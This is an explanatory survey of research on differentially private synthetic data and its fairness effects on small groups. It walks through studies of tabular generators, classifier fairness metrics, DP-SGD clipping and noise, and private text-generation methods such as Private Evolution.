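The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) ran a project called the Collaborative Research Cycle, which invited companies, universities and agencies to try their methods on the same survey records. By 2023, the project had collected 453 protected versions of the data made with 33 techniques, and 258 of those versions used differential privacy (Sen, Task and colleagues, 2023, *Diverse Community Data for Benchmarking Data Privacy Algorithms*).

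The project highlights a risk that doesn't depend on a group's size. Suppose two groups each have 1,000 people, with four levels of education and four of income, spread evenly across the occupied cells of the table. In the first group, education completely determines income, so only four cells are occupied, with 250 people in each. In the second, education and income are unrelated, so all 16 cells are occupied, with about 62 people in each. Noise with a standard deviation of 14 is about 6% of a cell's count in the first group and 23% in the second. Sen and colleagues call this spread across cells dispersal. They measure it by dividing the number of occupied cells after adding an attribute by the number before. Adding income to education gives a ratio of 1 for the first group and 4 for the second. They also prove that the upper and lower limits on this ratio rise as the new attribute becomes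 less predictable from the others.

To test this in practice, they compared the four largest groups by race and sex in a sample of 27,254 people from 20 areas across the US, leaving out the least accurate versions of the data. The data was generally less accurate for more dispersed groups, although some methods did about equally well for all four. Contributors chose their own methods and settings, so the comparison shows that this can happen, but not how often it does in ordinary use.

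Two of the better methods, MST at an epsilon of 10 and a decision-tree method called CART, produced the kind of error seen in the town. Both made the link between high education and high income slightly too strong for Black women, the most dispersed of the four groups. Sen and colleagues warn that this could hide a real disparity. CART had no formal privacy guarantee, so noise for differential privacy can't explain its error. A decision tree can in principle treat a small group separately, but it may never do so if other ways of dividing people improve its predictions more. The Census Bureau's experimental survey file also uses decision trees, which is a good reason to test it separately for each group.

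Some neural generators did far worse. The data from one of them, ADSGAN, contained no children at all.

Near-perfect accuracy for every group can also be a sign that the synthetic data leaks real records. One contributor added noise to the count of each complete combination of attributes, at an epsilon of 10. Laplace noise at that setting has a standard deviation of 0.14, so rounding to whole numbers usually removes it. The result satisfied differential privacy but reproduced every unique person's record exactly. MST, at the same epsilon, did so for 13.6% of unique people. With the demographic attributes used to compare the groups, no method in the archive was accurate overall, fair to all four groups and free of significant leaks.

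## Classifiers trained on private synthetic tables

A synthetic file can put a sixth of a group's members in the wrong categories and still train a good classifier if the errors are in columns the classifier hardly uses. But a small error in one important relationship can ruin the classifier's predictions for a group. Researchers therefore test the classifiers themselves, and their results conflict. Some found that private synthetic data harm small groups most, while others found no effect or smaller gaps between groups.

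### Training on synthetic records and testing on real people

Most of these studies use the same design, known as train on synthetic, test on real:

1. Split the real records at random, for example 80% for training and 20% for testing.
2. Fit a private generator to the training records and draw a synthetic file from it.
3. Train a classifier on the synthetic file.
4. Apply the classifier to the real test records and compute the results for each group.
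5. Train the same kind of classifier on the real training records and test it on the same people.

The last step shows how unfair the classifier would have been without the synthetic data. Because the generator's noise is random, researchers repeat the whole procedure, often ten times or more.

### What the fairness measures count

In an invented example, a hospital tests a diabetes classifier on 1,000 patients who speak the majority language and 200 who speak a minority language. In the first group, 10% have diabetes, compared with 30% in the second.

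| Group | Diabetes, flagged | Diabetes, missed | No diabetes, flagged | No diabetes, cleared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority | 80 | 20 | 90 | 810 |
| Minority | 36 | 24 | 14 | 126 |

The usual measures compare rates computed from such a table.

| Rate | Majority | Minority |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy (patients classified correctly) | 89% | 81% |
| True positive rate, or recall (patients with diabetes who are flagged) | 80% | 60% |
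| False positive rate (patients without diabetes who are flagged) | 10% | 10% |
| Share of all patients flagged | 17% | 25% |

Equal opportunity requires equal true positive rates. This classifier's rates differ by 20 percentage points, since it misses 40% of diabetics in the minority and 20% in the majority. Equalized odds requires equal false positive rates as well. Statistical parity requires the classifier to flag the same share of each group. This classifier flags a larger share of the minority than of the majority, but still flags too few of the minority's diabetics.

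A classifier that flagged nobody would satisfy all three definitions. It would also be right about 90% of the majority and 70% of the minority, so its accuracy would not look especially low. Some studies therefore also report the AUROC, the probability that the classifier gives a random person with the condition a higher score than a random person without it. Random guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5.

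### An experiment that varied the size of the group

Ganev, Oprisanu and De Cristofaro (2022) used two datasets of personal records in *Robin Hood and Matthew Effects*. The Adult dataset comes from the 1994 US census database, and the task is to predict who earns more than $50,000 a year. The other dataset holds about 50,000 discharges from Texas hospitals in 2013, and the task is to predict who stayed at least a week. They removed records so that the less common sex made up 50%, 25%, 10%, 5% or 1% of the dataset, and so that half of each sex had each outcome. The results therefore could not be explained by one sex having the outcome more often than the other.

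The researchers tested three generators at epsilons from 0.01 to 100 and without privacy protection. They fitted each generator ten times at each setting, drew ten synthetic tables from each fit, and trained a logistic regression, a simple classifier, on every table.

PrivBayes, one of the generators built on tables of counts, made the smaller group too large. The effect was greater when privacy was stronger and when the original group sizes were more unequal. PATE-GAN, a neural generator, shrank the smaller group instead. When that group made up less than 10% of the Adult data or less than 25% of the Texas data, PATE-GAN produced hardly any of its members at any epsilon above 0.01. The paper's title refers to the first effect as Robin Hood and the second as Matthew, after the Gospel verse in which those who have are given more. A third generator, DP-WGAN, roughly preserved the groups' shares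 at epsilons above 0.1.

With all three generators, accuracy fell more for the smaller group, whether the synthetic file contained too many of its members or too few. The paper shows this mostly in graphs, but it gives thresholds for a related test of private classifiers trained directly on the real Adult records. When women were half of the file, accuracy fell more for women than for men only at epsilons of 0.1 or less. The threshold rose to 1 when women were 10% or 25% of the file, to 10 when they were 5%, and to 100 when they were 1%. A very small group can therefore lose more accuracy even when the formal privacy guarantee is almost meaningless. Classifiers trained on PrivBayes data behaved most like these private classifiers.

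The researchers also split people by age, sex and race together, which gave between 16 and 27 groups of at least 25 people. Accuracy fell for nearly all of these groups. The exceptions were small groups whose results varied widely from run to run.

PATE-GAN also created a link between sex and the outcome at epsilons of 0.1 or less, although the prepared data had none. In the Texas data, it strengthened the link between a long stay and a patient's combined age, sex and race group at every epsilon tested. A model trained on such a file would rely too much on these traits.

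Ganev and colleagues also ran tests on images of handwritten digits. When they cut the number of eights to a tenth of the usual, PATE-GAN produced no eights at all, even without privacy protection. When they cut it to a quarter, classifiers also got worse at recognising twos, fives and nines, which resemble eights. They speculate that private synthetic data could similarly harm people who resemble a small group without belonging to it.

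### Why a larger group can still lose accuracy

PrivBayes adds Laplace noise to its tables, replaces negative counts with zero and rescales the rest into proportions. As in the school-district example, this makes small counts too high on average. The table below applies the same formula to the hypothetical hospital's 10,000 patients. The calculation assumes that PrivBayes uses a single table of language, diabetes, sex and ten age bands, and that each group is spread evenly over sexes and ages.

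| | Real records | ε = 0.1 | ε = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minority share of the file | 2% | 3.2% | 17% |
| Diabetes rate in the minority | 30% | 41% | 49% |
| Diabetes rate in the majority | 10% | 10% | 15% |

The additional minority patients come from noise, which is about as likely to create a patient with diabetes as one without. They therefore pull the group's diabetes rate towards 50%, and would also weaken the links between diabetes and age and sex. The classifier has more minority records to learn from, but they describe the real minority less accurately.

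PATE-GAN trains one neural network to generate records and others, called discriminators, to distinguish them from real ones. To protect privacy, the method divides the real records among many "teacher" discriminators, which vote on whether a generated record looks real. The method adds noise to the votes and uses them to train a "student" discriminator, and the generator learns from the student. If the hospital used 50 teachers, each would train on 200 patients, about four of them minority speakers. With so few examples, a teacher could easily reject even a realistic record of a minority speaker, and the generator would learn to produce fewer such records.

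Ganev and colleagues similarly suggest that when synthetic data loses part of a small group, the classifier has too few examples of that group, however realistic they are. Privacy noise can't be the only cause of the loss, since PATE-GAN also lost small groups without it.

### Bullwinkel's comparison and the effect of undersampling

In *Can You Fake It Until You Make It?*, Cheng, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2021) trained classifiers on private synthetic images. Later papers summarise the findings differently. According to Ganev and colleagues, the classifiers lost much of their accuracy and the majority gained influence over their predictions, but measures of unfairness between groups did not get worse. Pereira, Kshirsagar and colleagues (2021), in *An Analysis of the Deployment of Models Trained on Private Tabular Synthetic Data*, cite the same study as evidence that synthetic images can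 increase disparities. Both could be right if they refer to different measures. Ganev and colleagues also note that the study used a single generator and judged usefulness only on balanced synthetic datasets, so it could not detect harm from a change in a group's share of the data.

In *Evaluating the Fairness Impact of Differentially Private Synthetic Data*, Bullwinkel, Grabarz and colleagues (2022) focused on that share. They compared four generators on two income datasets, Adult and a newer file from the American Community Survey, and on COMPAS, a file of criminal defendants used to predict reoffending. The groups were women and men in the income data and two racial groups in COMPAS. They ran each generator ten times on each dataset at every whole-number epsilon from 1 to 8, producing 80 synthetic files per generator and dataset.

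Three of the generators, two of them neural, often reduced the share of the rarest combination of group and outcome, such as women with high incomes. On average, classifiers trained on their data had larger gaps between groups in true and false positive rates than classifiers trained on real records. On the newer income data, the gaps were nearly twice as large. MST, the generator that links attributes in a tree, kept the rarest combination at almost exactly its real share. Classifiers trained on its data had about the same fairness as those trained on real data and similar accuracy, so in this study the unchanged fairness did not come from worse predictions.

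The researchers then balanced the real data before fitting the generators. They randomly discarded records from the three larger combinations of group and outcome until all four were the same size. This made the classifiers fairer with virtually no further loss of accuracy, although the three weaker generators still produced much less accurate classifiers than MST did.

In the hypothetical hospital, the rarest combination is the 60 minority speakers with diabetes, so this method would keep 60 patient records from each combination and discard the other 9,760. The remaining data would show a diabetes rate of 50% in both groups, so a classifier trained on them would flag far too many patients unless the hospital corrected for the inflated rate.

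The method also weakens the privacy guarantee, which the paper does not discuss. If one more minority speaker with diabetes joined the data, the hospital would keep 61 patients of each kind instead of 60. Adding that one person would change four records, so the guaranteed epsilon for that person could be four times the generator's stated value. The weaker guarantee affects members of the rarest combination, who are already the easiest to identify.

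### When smaller gaps come from worse predictions

Pereira, Kshirsagar and colleagues (2024), in *Assessment of differentially private synthetic data for utility and fairness*, compared eight generators, including AIM, at epsilons from 0.5 to 10. AIM chooses the tables it measures one at a time. The table below shows results for the Adult data at an epsilon of 5. The accuracy and gap figures come from the paper, while the share of high earners that the classifier found is derived from the paper's figures for accuracy and for how many people the classifier labelled as high earners.

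| Training data | Accuracy, women | Accuracy, men | High-earning women found | High-earning men found | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real | 92.4% | 80.4% | 40% | 58% | 17 |
| AIM | 91.9% | 79.4% | 35% | 56% | 21 |
| MST | 91.4% | 75.6% | 25% | 29% | 4 |
| PrivBayes | 89.2% | 70.9% | 2% | 12% | 9 |
| PATE-GAN | 89.2% | 69.5% | 0% | 0% | 0 |

Classifiers trained on data from MST, PrivBayes and PATE-GAN found fewer high earners of both sexes. The share found was higher among men to begin with and fell further, so the gap between the sexes shrank and all three generators appear to improve fairness when it is measured by equal opportunity. PATE-GAN gets a perfect score because its classifier labelled almost nobody a high earner. Pereira and colleagues noticed this problem with the neural generators and warn that such a classifier only appears fair.

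Accuracy is misleading here too. With PrivBayes, the classifier found almost none of the high-earning women, yet its accuracy fell by just 3 points for women, compared with almost 10 for men. Only 10.9% of women in the data had high incomes, so a classifier can miss them all and still be right about 89% of women. Even with AIM, which came closest to the real data, accuracy fell by half a point for women and a full point for men, but the share of high earners that the classifier found fell by about 5 points for women and 2 points for men.

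The PrivBayes files show the same distortion as the hospital example. In them, 25.9% of women had a high income, more than twice the real share, while the share for men rose only from 30.3% to 34.2%. If high incomes were scattered almost at random among women, no group of women would have a predicted chance of high income above 50%. That would explain why the classifier labelled so few women as high earners even though the files contained too many.

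On COMPAS, training classifiers on AIM's synthetic data instead of real data barely changed fairness or predictive performance. The gap in true positive rates between Black and white defendants was 20.1 points, compared with 20.4 for real data, and the AUROC was 0.683 instead of 0.684.

Pereira and colleagues also made a version of COMPAS in which they changed some outcomes to remove discrimination. A classifier trained on these corrected records predicted reoffending for 48.8% of Black defendants and 46.3% of white defendants. One trained on MST's synthetic version of the corrected records predicted it for 49.5% and 31.0%. The gap grew from 2.5 to 18.5 percentage points, though overall accuracy did not fall. MST probably preserved how race and reoffending each relate to other attributes, such as earlier crimes, but lost the researchers' correction to the outcomes. AIM and a related method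 did not reopen the gap.

### Testing on synthetic records as well

An organisation that receives only a synthetic file can't test its classifier on real records. Pereira and colleagues imitated this situation by testing each classifier on synthetic records as well as real ones. On the Adult data, the classifier trained with AIM had an AUROC of 0.882 on synthetic records and 0.886 on real ones. The classifier trained with DP-GAN, a neural generator, had an AUROC of 0.880 on synthetic records but only 0.667 on real ones. An organisation without real data would have judged the two classifiers almost equally good.

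Testing on synthetic data also understated unfairness. On the corrected COMPAS data, the synthetic test showed a gap of 9 points for MST when the real gap was 18.5, and almost no gap for PrivBayes when the real gap was 6.5. These errors are hard to avoid because the same generator produces both the training and test files. Any relationship the generator leaves out is missing from both, so the test can't detect the loss.

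### Results from 2026

Andrey and colleagues trained classifiers on real and synthetic American Community Survey records and measured how much AUROC each group lost with the synthetic ones. The synthetic data was at least twice as inaccurate for Black men as for white men. The table shows the losses, in hundredths of AUROC, when one generator was fitted to everyone.

| Generator | Epsilon | White men | White women | Black men | Black women |
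|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIM | 1 | 1.2 | 1.6 | 2.0 | 1.9 |
| AIM | No privacy noise | 0.7 | 1.1 | 1.3 | 1.5 |
| PrivBayes | 1 | 2.2 | 2.4 | 2.5 | 2.3 |
| PrivBayes | 10 | 1.4 | 1.6 | 2.4 | 1.8 |
| MST | 1 | 7.9 | 10.4 | 8.0 | 10.0 |
| MST | No privacy noise | 7.9 | 10.4 | 8.0 | 9.9 |

Losses were usually larger for Black people, but with AIM the difference between any two groups was less than one point. Much of the distortion in their synthetic records evidently did not matter for predicting income. With MST, losses were large for everyone and varied more by sex than by race. PrivBayes produced the most equal results across groups at an epsilon of 1, mainly because results for white people got worse.

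More accurate synthetic data for a group did not always improve predictions for its members. Fitting MST to each group separately at an epsilon of 10 halved the distance between Black men's synthetic and real records but doubled their loss in AUROC from 8 to 16 points. Andrey and colleagues suggest that the separate models may miss predictive information that a shared model captures better.

AUROC within a group measures only how well the classifier ranks that group's members. If a classifier scored every Black person too low, their ranking could stay the same, but more Black high earners would fall below the cut-off. These results therefore can't rule out gaps like the ones in the corrected COMPAS data.

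Angelozzi and Arcolezi (2026), in *Where to Intervene?*, tested AIM and MST with three kinds of classifier at twelve values of epsilon from 0.05 to 20, using Adult, COMPAS, survey data from Utah and an artificial dataset. They conclude that private synthetic data generally make predictions worse and can widen the gaps between groups. With MST, predictions were much worse than with real data even at the largest epsilons, which they attribute to MST's structure. Their main subject was fairness corrections, which on average narrowed the gaps in true positive rates and in the share of positive predictions but widened the gap in accuracy by two points.

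### Why the studies disagree

Studies disagree about the effect of epsilon largely because they tested different ranges. Bullwinkel and colleagues saw no clear effect between 1 and 8, where results varied more between runs than between epsilons. Ganev and colleagues tested values from 0.01 to 100 and found that stronger privacy made the differences between groups larger. Pereira and colleagues (2021) concluded that more privacy reduces accuracy but does not necessarily increase bias. With tens of thousands of records and an epsilon of at least 1, the choice of generator seems to matter more than epsilon. The thresholds in Ganev's experiment suggest that for groups of a few hundred people, noise could matter at much larger epsilons.

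The choice of generator explains more, although results for the same generator also conflict. Ganev and colleagues found that at epsilons below 10, classifiers trained on PATE-GAN data were more accurate than private classifiers trained on real records. Pereira and colleagues found that a classifier trained on PATE-GAN data had an AUROC of 0.21 on Adult, so it usually ranked high earners below low earners. Both teams used logistic regression, but Ganev's team had balanced the outcomes within each sex, which may have made the generator's task easier. Bullwinkel and colleagues suspect that neural generators need careful tuning for each dataset.

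MST did well in Bullwinkel's tests and badly in Andrey's, although both included income data from the same survey. MST's tree links only a few pairs of attributes directly, so the classifier's performance depends heavily on whether those pairs include the links that predict the outcome. Different columns can lead to a different tree and a very different classifier. An organisation therefore can't assume that MST will work on one file because it worked on another.

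Whether synthetic data appears to make a classifier more or less fair can depend on the fairness measure alone. On the Adult dataset, replacing real data with synthetic data from MST narrowed the gap in true positive rates from 17 percentage points to 4 but widened the gap in accuracy from 12 points to 16.

A model may also have larger gaps in accuracy between groups simply because it is less accurate. In work summarised by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, researchers trained private models on real images and found gaps similar to those in non-private models of the same accuracy. The studies of synthetic tables described here compare their classifiers with more accurate ones trained on real data, so they can show that a group was harmed, but not whether privacy protection harms it more than an equal loss of accuracy from another cause would.

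### Health records and groups too small to test

Most of these experiments study fairly large groups. Women make up about a third of the Adult data, and Black defendants about half of COMPAS. Ganev's experiment, which shrank a group while holding the outcomes constant, is the best evidence that size itself matters. But it compared men and women, who differ less in some respects than language or ethnic minorities may differ from a majority.

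Evidence from health records is especially thin. The main example is the Texas discharges in the same experiment. Pereira and colleagues list six earlier studies that used private synthetic tables for machine learning. One of them, by Movahedi and colleagues in 2023, used health data but did not compare groups. The two studies from 2026 used census, court and artificial data. The work summarised by the Montreal institute used real chest X-rays, and private models did not classify them systematically worse than non-private models did.

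A single hospital could hardly settle the question for a small minority. Only about six of the 20 minority speakers in the hypothetical hospital's test set would have diabetes. A classifier that found four of the six would have a true positive rate of 67%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 22% to 96%. Generating a hundred synthetic files would average out the generator's randomness, but every result would still depend on the same six patients. To measure a true positive rate of around 80% to within 5 points, the hospital would need about 250 minority patients with diabetes in its test set. That would require a test set with roughly 820 minority patients, and the whole hospital has only 200.

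## Private synthetic text and rare ways of writing

Tables often have a column for language or ethnicity, so anyone who holds the real records can compare them with the synthetic ones for each group. Free text usually has no such column. A dialect consists of spellings, words and phrases scattered across many messages, and a generator can lose all of them and still produce fluent text.

Developers mostly make private synthetic text in one of two ways, according to *Distributed and Private Textual Data Synthesis from Embeddings* (2026). They can train a language model on the private texts with differential privacy, then use it to generate new texts. Or they can generate candidate texts with a model trained on other data, and use the private texts only to choose among them.

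### Clipping and noise in training

The usual way to train a neural network privately is DP-SGD, short for differentially private stochastic gradient descent. Ordinary training computes a gradient for each example, which is a list of numbers saying how to change the model's parameters to reduce its error on that example. The length of this list, treated as an arrow, is its norm. A large norm means that the example pulls hard on the model, usually because the model still handles it badly. DP-SGD repeats four steps:

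1. Draw a random batch of examples and compute the gradient g of each.
2. Clip every gradient whose norm exceeds a limit C, which means replacing g with g × min(1, C/‖g‖).
3. Add up the clipped gradients, and add random noise with a standard deviation of z × C to each parameter's total.
4. Divide by the batch size and update the model.

After clipping, no example can change the total by more than C, so noise in proportion to C is enough to hide it.

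Suppose a batch has 990 examples in the standard language, each with a gradient norm of 0.5, and 10 in a rare dialect, each with a norm of 5. If the gradients within each group all point in the same direction, their sum has a norm of 495 for the standard language and 50 for the dialect. Clipping each gradient to a maximum norm of 1 doesn't change the first total but cuts the second to 10, so the dialect's share of the two totals falls from 9% to 2%.

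With z at 0.8, the noise in any one direction has a standard deviation of 0.8, which is small next to 10. But a rarer dialect might appear only once in every ten batches. If its pull stayed the same over 100 batches, it would total 10 after clipping, while the total noise in that direction would have a standard deviation of about 8. Without clipping, the pull would have totaled 50.

Raising the limit to 5 would leave the rare examples unclipped, but the noise would also have to be five times as large. The rare pull would be just as hard to distinguish from the noise as before, and the common pull would be five times harder to distinguish. Engineers who tune the limit for overall accuracy therefore have a reason to keep it low.

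### The first evidence of unequal losses

Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov (2019), in *Differential Privacy Has Disparate Impact on Model Accuracy*, were the first to show that DP-SGD reduces accuracy more for some groups than for others. In one test, they trained models to tell positive tweets from negative ones, using 60,000 tweets in standard American English and 1,000 in African-American English. The private models, with epsilons of 3.87 and 8.99, classified the standard tweets almost perfectly, but they lost much more accuracy on the African-American English tweets than the non-private model did.

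The test is weaker evidence about dialect than it looks. Private training went badly at first, so the researchers made the task easier by adding an emoji to 90% of the tweets, with a different emoji for each combination of dialect and sentiment. The private models may therefore mainly have failed to learn two rare emojis.

An experiment with handwritten digits tested clipping and noise separately and together. The researchers cut the eights in the training data to 500, against about 6,000 of each other digit. The non-private model recognised 97% of the eights. Models trained with clipping alone or noise alone recognised 93%. A model trained with both, at an epsilon of 6.23, recognised only 77%, while its accuracy on twos was still 98%. Clipping and noise together kept the model from learning the eights well, so their gradients remained large throughout private training. Training for longer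 didn't close the gap. With only 50 eights, the model could not learn them at any epsilon below 10.

The team also trained models to predict the next word in Reddit posts by 80,000 users. The privacy guarantee covered each user rather than each post, and the epsilon was above 10. The private and non-private models were almost equally accurate overall, at about 18%, but the private ones used a smaller vocabulary and favored very popular words. They did worse for users with vocabularies of 500 to 1,000 words and much better for users with tiny ones. Popular words make up most of any text, so the loss barely affected overall accuracy.

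Privacy protection can also make models worse at learning less common combinations of ordinary words. *De-amplifying Bias from Differential Privacy in Language Model Fine-tuning* (2024) found that private fine-tuning, which trains an existing model further with privacy protection, strengthened gender, racial and religious bias. It attributes this to the models learning less from combinations that were rare in the training text, such as those that go against a gender stereotype.

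### Why rare cases can require memorising

Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, gave a theoretical reason to expect such losses. He models data as a mixture of many subpopulations, a few of them common and most of them rare. A dataset will then contain many subpopulations with a single example each. If nothing else in the data reveals the right label for such an example, the model has to memorise it. Feldman measures memorisation as

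memorisation = P(correct label for the example, if trained on it) − P(correct label, if trained without it).

Some of these single examples are flukes, and memorising them is useless. Others come from subpopulations that will appear again in new data, so memorising one example helps with all the later ones. One example isn't enough to distinguish the two kinds, so the most accurate strategy is to memorise both.

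A learner that doesn't fit examples that are the only one of their kind can be much less accurate. Feldman considers a case with 50,000 subpopulations and 50,000 examples, in which the second most common subpopulation is half as frequent as the first, the third a third as frequent, and so on. About 17% of the examples are the only one from their subpopulation. With ten possible labels, the best achievable error rate is about 15%, and a learner that doesn't fit these single examples has an error rate about 7 percentage points higher.

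Differential privacy limits this kind of memorisation. Suppose a text in a rare dialect has one of ten labels, and a model trained without it would guess the label correctly 10% of the time. At an epsilon of 1 and a δ of zero, including the text can raise this to at most 27%, since 0.10 × e is about 0.27. As with the hospital's 200 minority speakers, the limit is much looser for several people. With five texts that provide the same evidence for the label, the limit would be above 99%. Whether a model learns from the five depends on the training method, and the clipping example suggests that DP-SGD often won't.

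Feldman's results concern classifiers, which have one right answer per example. A text generator doesn't have to reproduce any particular message to represent a dialect, so his results apply to text generators only by analogy.

### What later work changed

Later studies confirmed that private training can harm groups unequally, but the smallest group does not always lose the most accuracy. *Removing Disparate Impact of Differentially Private Stochastic Gradient Descent on Model Accuracy* (2020) reports one test in which well-represented classes lost 7 percentage points of accuracy and the underrepresented class lost 68. On two tables of personal records, however, the minority did not always lose more. In one case, men lost more accuracy than women, although the non-private model had been less accurate for women. A group's accuracy loss depends on the complexity of its data as well as its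 size, because complicated examples also produce large gradients. *Differential Privacy in Two-Layer Networks* (2026) derives a similar result mathematically for small networks, where the inequality comes from clipping, unequal group sizes and differences in how strong each group's distinguishing features are.

Another possibility was that researchers had trained their private models badly. Most early studies reused settings, such as the learning rate, that worked well without privacy. A 2023 study by de Oliveira and colleagues suggested that choosing settings for the private model itself could prevent the unequal harm. *Private and Fair Machine Learning* (Demelius, Kowald and colleagues, 2025) tested this on four tables and two image collections at an epsilon of 5. Before tuning, private training significantly widened the gap in accuracy between groups on four of the six datasets. Tuning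 made the private models more accurate on all six. It narrowed the accuracy gap on three, but it removed privacy's effect on the gap in only one, a dataset of criminal defendants. Tuning also reduces privacy somewhat, because it involves training on the private data many times.

Demelius and colleagues did not test text, but they cite a 2022 study by Hansen and colleagues that found unequal losses on two text datasets.

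Mangold, Perrot and colleagues (2022), in *Differential Privacy has Bounded Impact on Fairness in Classification*, proved that for some models the harm cannot exceed a certain size. They compare a private classifier with the best non-private one of the same type. For measures such as equal opportunity, the difference in fairness between the two is, with high probability, at most

K × √p / (n × ε),

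where p is the number of parameters, n is the number of training records, and K is larger for groups whose members lie close to the classifier's dividing line. With ten times as many records, the possible harm is about a tenth as large.

At an epsilon of 1, with men and women as the groups, the limit was about 10 percentage points for a classifier trained on 182,000 photos of celebrities and about 0.3 points for one trained on 1.5 million US survey records. Below about 100,000 records, the limit was too loose to be informative, so it would not help the hypothetical hospital with 10,000 patients. The proof also requires a simple type of model in which training has a single best solution, such as a suitably regularised logistic regression, and language models are not of this type. The guarantee is relative to the best non-private classifier, so if that classifier already performs badly on a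 dialect, a private one that performs equally badly still satisfies the limit.

### Text from privately trained generators

To produce synthetic text this way, a developer fine-tunes an existing language model on the private texts with DP-SGD and then samples from it. Çano and Habernal (2025), in *Differentially-private text generation degrades output language quality*, did this with five models and three collections: interviews about how someone died, posts about mental health, and book summaries. In the results they discuss in detail, texts generated at an epsilon of 1 were 43% to 83% shorter than texts generated without privacy protection (the paper's figure of "at least 77%" divides the difference by the shorter length). They also had more grammatical errors, and their share of distinct two-word sequences was 10% to 29% lower.

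Classifiers trained on the synthetic interviews still identified causes of death almost as well as classifiers trained on the real ones. Recognising a book's genre was much harder, because there were 227 genres and only about 16,500 summaries. At an epsilon of 1, accuracy was 9% to 10%, compared with 31% to 40% for synthetic text made without privacy protection. This fits the idea that private training loses details that appear in few examples. But the figures are averages over all genres and writers, so they don't show whether rare genres or unusual styles lost more.

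The most direct evidence about groups comes from Ramesh, Bauer and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Differentially Private Synthetic Data Generation in High-Stakes Domains*. They fine-tuned a model with 1.3 billion parameters on notes from a Boston hospital, trained classifiers to assign diagnoses using synthetic notes the model generated, and tested the classifiers on real notes. For comparison, they generated notes with a larger medical model by putting a few real notes in its prompt, without any formal privacy protection.

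The table gives the F1 score, averaged over diagnoses. F1 combines the share of true cases a classifier finds with the share of its positive answers that are right. The gap is the sum of the differences between each group's rate of missed diagnoses and the overall rate.

| Training notes | F1, 3 diagnoses | F1, 10 diagnoses | Gap by race | Gap by gender |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real | 0.90 | 0.67 | 0.35 | 0.04 |
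| Synthetic, no privacy noise | 0.87 | 0.61 | 0.39 | 0.02 |
| Synthetic, ε = 8 | 0.85 | 0.40 | 0.53 | 0.04 |
| Synthetic, larger model with examples in its prompt | not tested | 0.47 | 0.49 | 0.04 |

Private synthetic notes widened the racial gap by half but did not change the gender gap. The researchers specified which race the generator should write about and kept the real proportions, so a shortage of notes about minority patients can't explain the wider racial gap. The notes themselves must have been less useful for some groups.

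However, privacy noise may not be the specific cause. The larger model added no noise, and its notes produced almost as wide a racial gap. Its classifier was also inaccurate overall, so part of the gap may occur with any classifier that misses many diagnoses. Performance also seems to have fallen more on the rarer diagnoses. With ten diagnoses at an epsilon of 8, F1 fell by 27 points when every diagnosis was weighted equally, but by 16 points when frequent diagnoses were weighted more heavily.

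The study has two limits as evidence about rare ways of writing. Doctors and nurses wrote the notes, so the groups differ in what the notes describe, not in how the patients write. The comparison also leaves out the smallest racial groups, because it includes only those with more than 100 notes in the test set.

### A language model trained privately from the start

Private fine-tuning protects only the texts used in fine-tuning. Google trained *VaultGemma* (2025), a one-billion-parameter model, entirely with DP-SGD on 13 trillion tokens (words or parts of words) of mostly English text. The guarantee, an epsilon of at most 2, applies to each sequence of 1,024 tokens rather than to everything one person wrote, and repeated copies of a document count as separate.

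Training at this scale can make the signal from a rare dialect stronger than the noise. Each batch had about 518,000 sequences, and z was 0.61. A dialect that accounted for one sequence in 100,000 would appear about five times per batch. Together, those sequences could contribute up to 5 clipping units to the update, against noise of 0.61 in any one direction. Across 13 trillion tokens, the dialect would account for roughly 127,000 sequences. A hospital that fine-tunes a model on a few thousand notes has far fewer examples to learn from.

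The developers compared VaultGemma with Gemma 3, a non-private model of the same size. On a test of reasoning about social situations, VaultGemma scored 46 and Gemma 3 scored 49. On trivia questions, the scores were 11 and 40. Trivia depends on facts that may appear in only a few documents, so we would expect this pattern if Feldman's argument is right. However, the comparison does not isolate the effect of privacy, because Gemma 3 also had a newer training recipe.

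*The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (2026) scored the factual accuracy of texts that the two models wrote. VaultGemma's average accuracy was lower on all three sets of topics: 43% against 52% on artificial intelligence, 40% against 50% on science, and 22% against 27% on a third set. These scores do not separate common topics from rare ones. The VaultGemma report gives only overall benchmark scores, with none for dialects, languages other than English or rare topics.

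### Private Evolution

Many of the strongest language models are available only as a paid service, so outside developers can't fine-tune them with DP-SGD. Private Evolution avoids this problem by never training a model on the private texts. *Differentially Private Synthetic Data via Foundation Model APIs 1* (2023) introduced it for images, and Xie, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Differentially Private Synthetic Data via Foundation Model APIs 2*, adapted it to text. For restaurant reviews, their version works as follows:

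1. A language model writes a large set of reviews from a general prompt, without seeing any private ones.
2. A second model converts every review, synthetic or private, into an embedding, a list of numbers that places texts with similar content close together.
3. Each private review counts as one vote for the synthetic review nearest to it.
4. The developer adds random noise to every vote count, including the zeros, and keeps the reviews with the highest noisy counts.
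5. The language model rewrites the survivors, by rephrasing them or filling in words that the developer has blanked out. The survivors and their variations go into the next round of voting.

Each private review changes a single count by one, so the noise has to hide only one vote per round. The original reviews affect the result only through these counts.

### Five speakers of a dialect

Suppose 10,000 people each contribute one private message and get one vote, and five of them write in a dialect. A language model generates 1,000 messages, one of them in the dialect. The five dialect writers' votes go to that message. The other 9,995 votes go to 150 messages in the standard language, about 67 each, and the remaining 849 messages get none.

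The developer keeps the top 200 messages. Without noise, the dialect message would rank 151st and be kept. If the developer runs ten rounds with a total epsilon of 1 and a δ of 1/100,000, the noise on each count has a standard deviation of about 12. The 150 popular messages are still safe, but the last 50 places are now split between the dialect message and 849 messages that have no votes. The dialect message has about a 13% chance of being kept, compared with 6% for each message with no votes, but there are so many of those that they take nearly all of the 50 places. If the dialect message is kept, it goes through the same noisy selection in the next round.

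With 50 dialect speakers instead of five, the message would almost certainly survive if they all voted for it. But if the model had proposed ten dialect messages on different topics, they might split their votes, leaving each message with only five.

Selection by popularity can remove the dialect even without noise. If the developer kept only the 150 most popular messages, the message ranked 151st would be dropped no matter how weak the privacy protection was.

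### Apple's version

In 2025 Apple described a similar method for improving features such as email summaries. Apple writes synthetic emails with a language model and sends their embeddings to the devices of users who have agreed to share analytics. Each device compares the embeddings with a small sample of the user's recent emails, which never leave the device, and reports which synthetic email is closest. Apple learns which synthetic emails are chosen most often and can generate variations of them for another round. For example, if an email about playing tennis is chosen often, the next set might include one about soccer.

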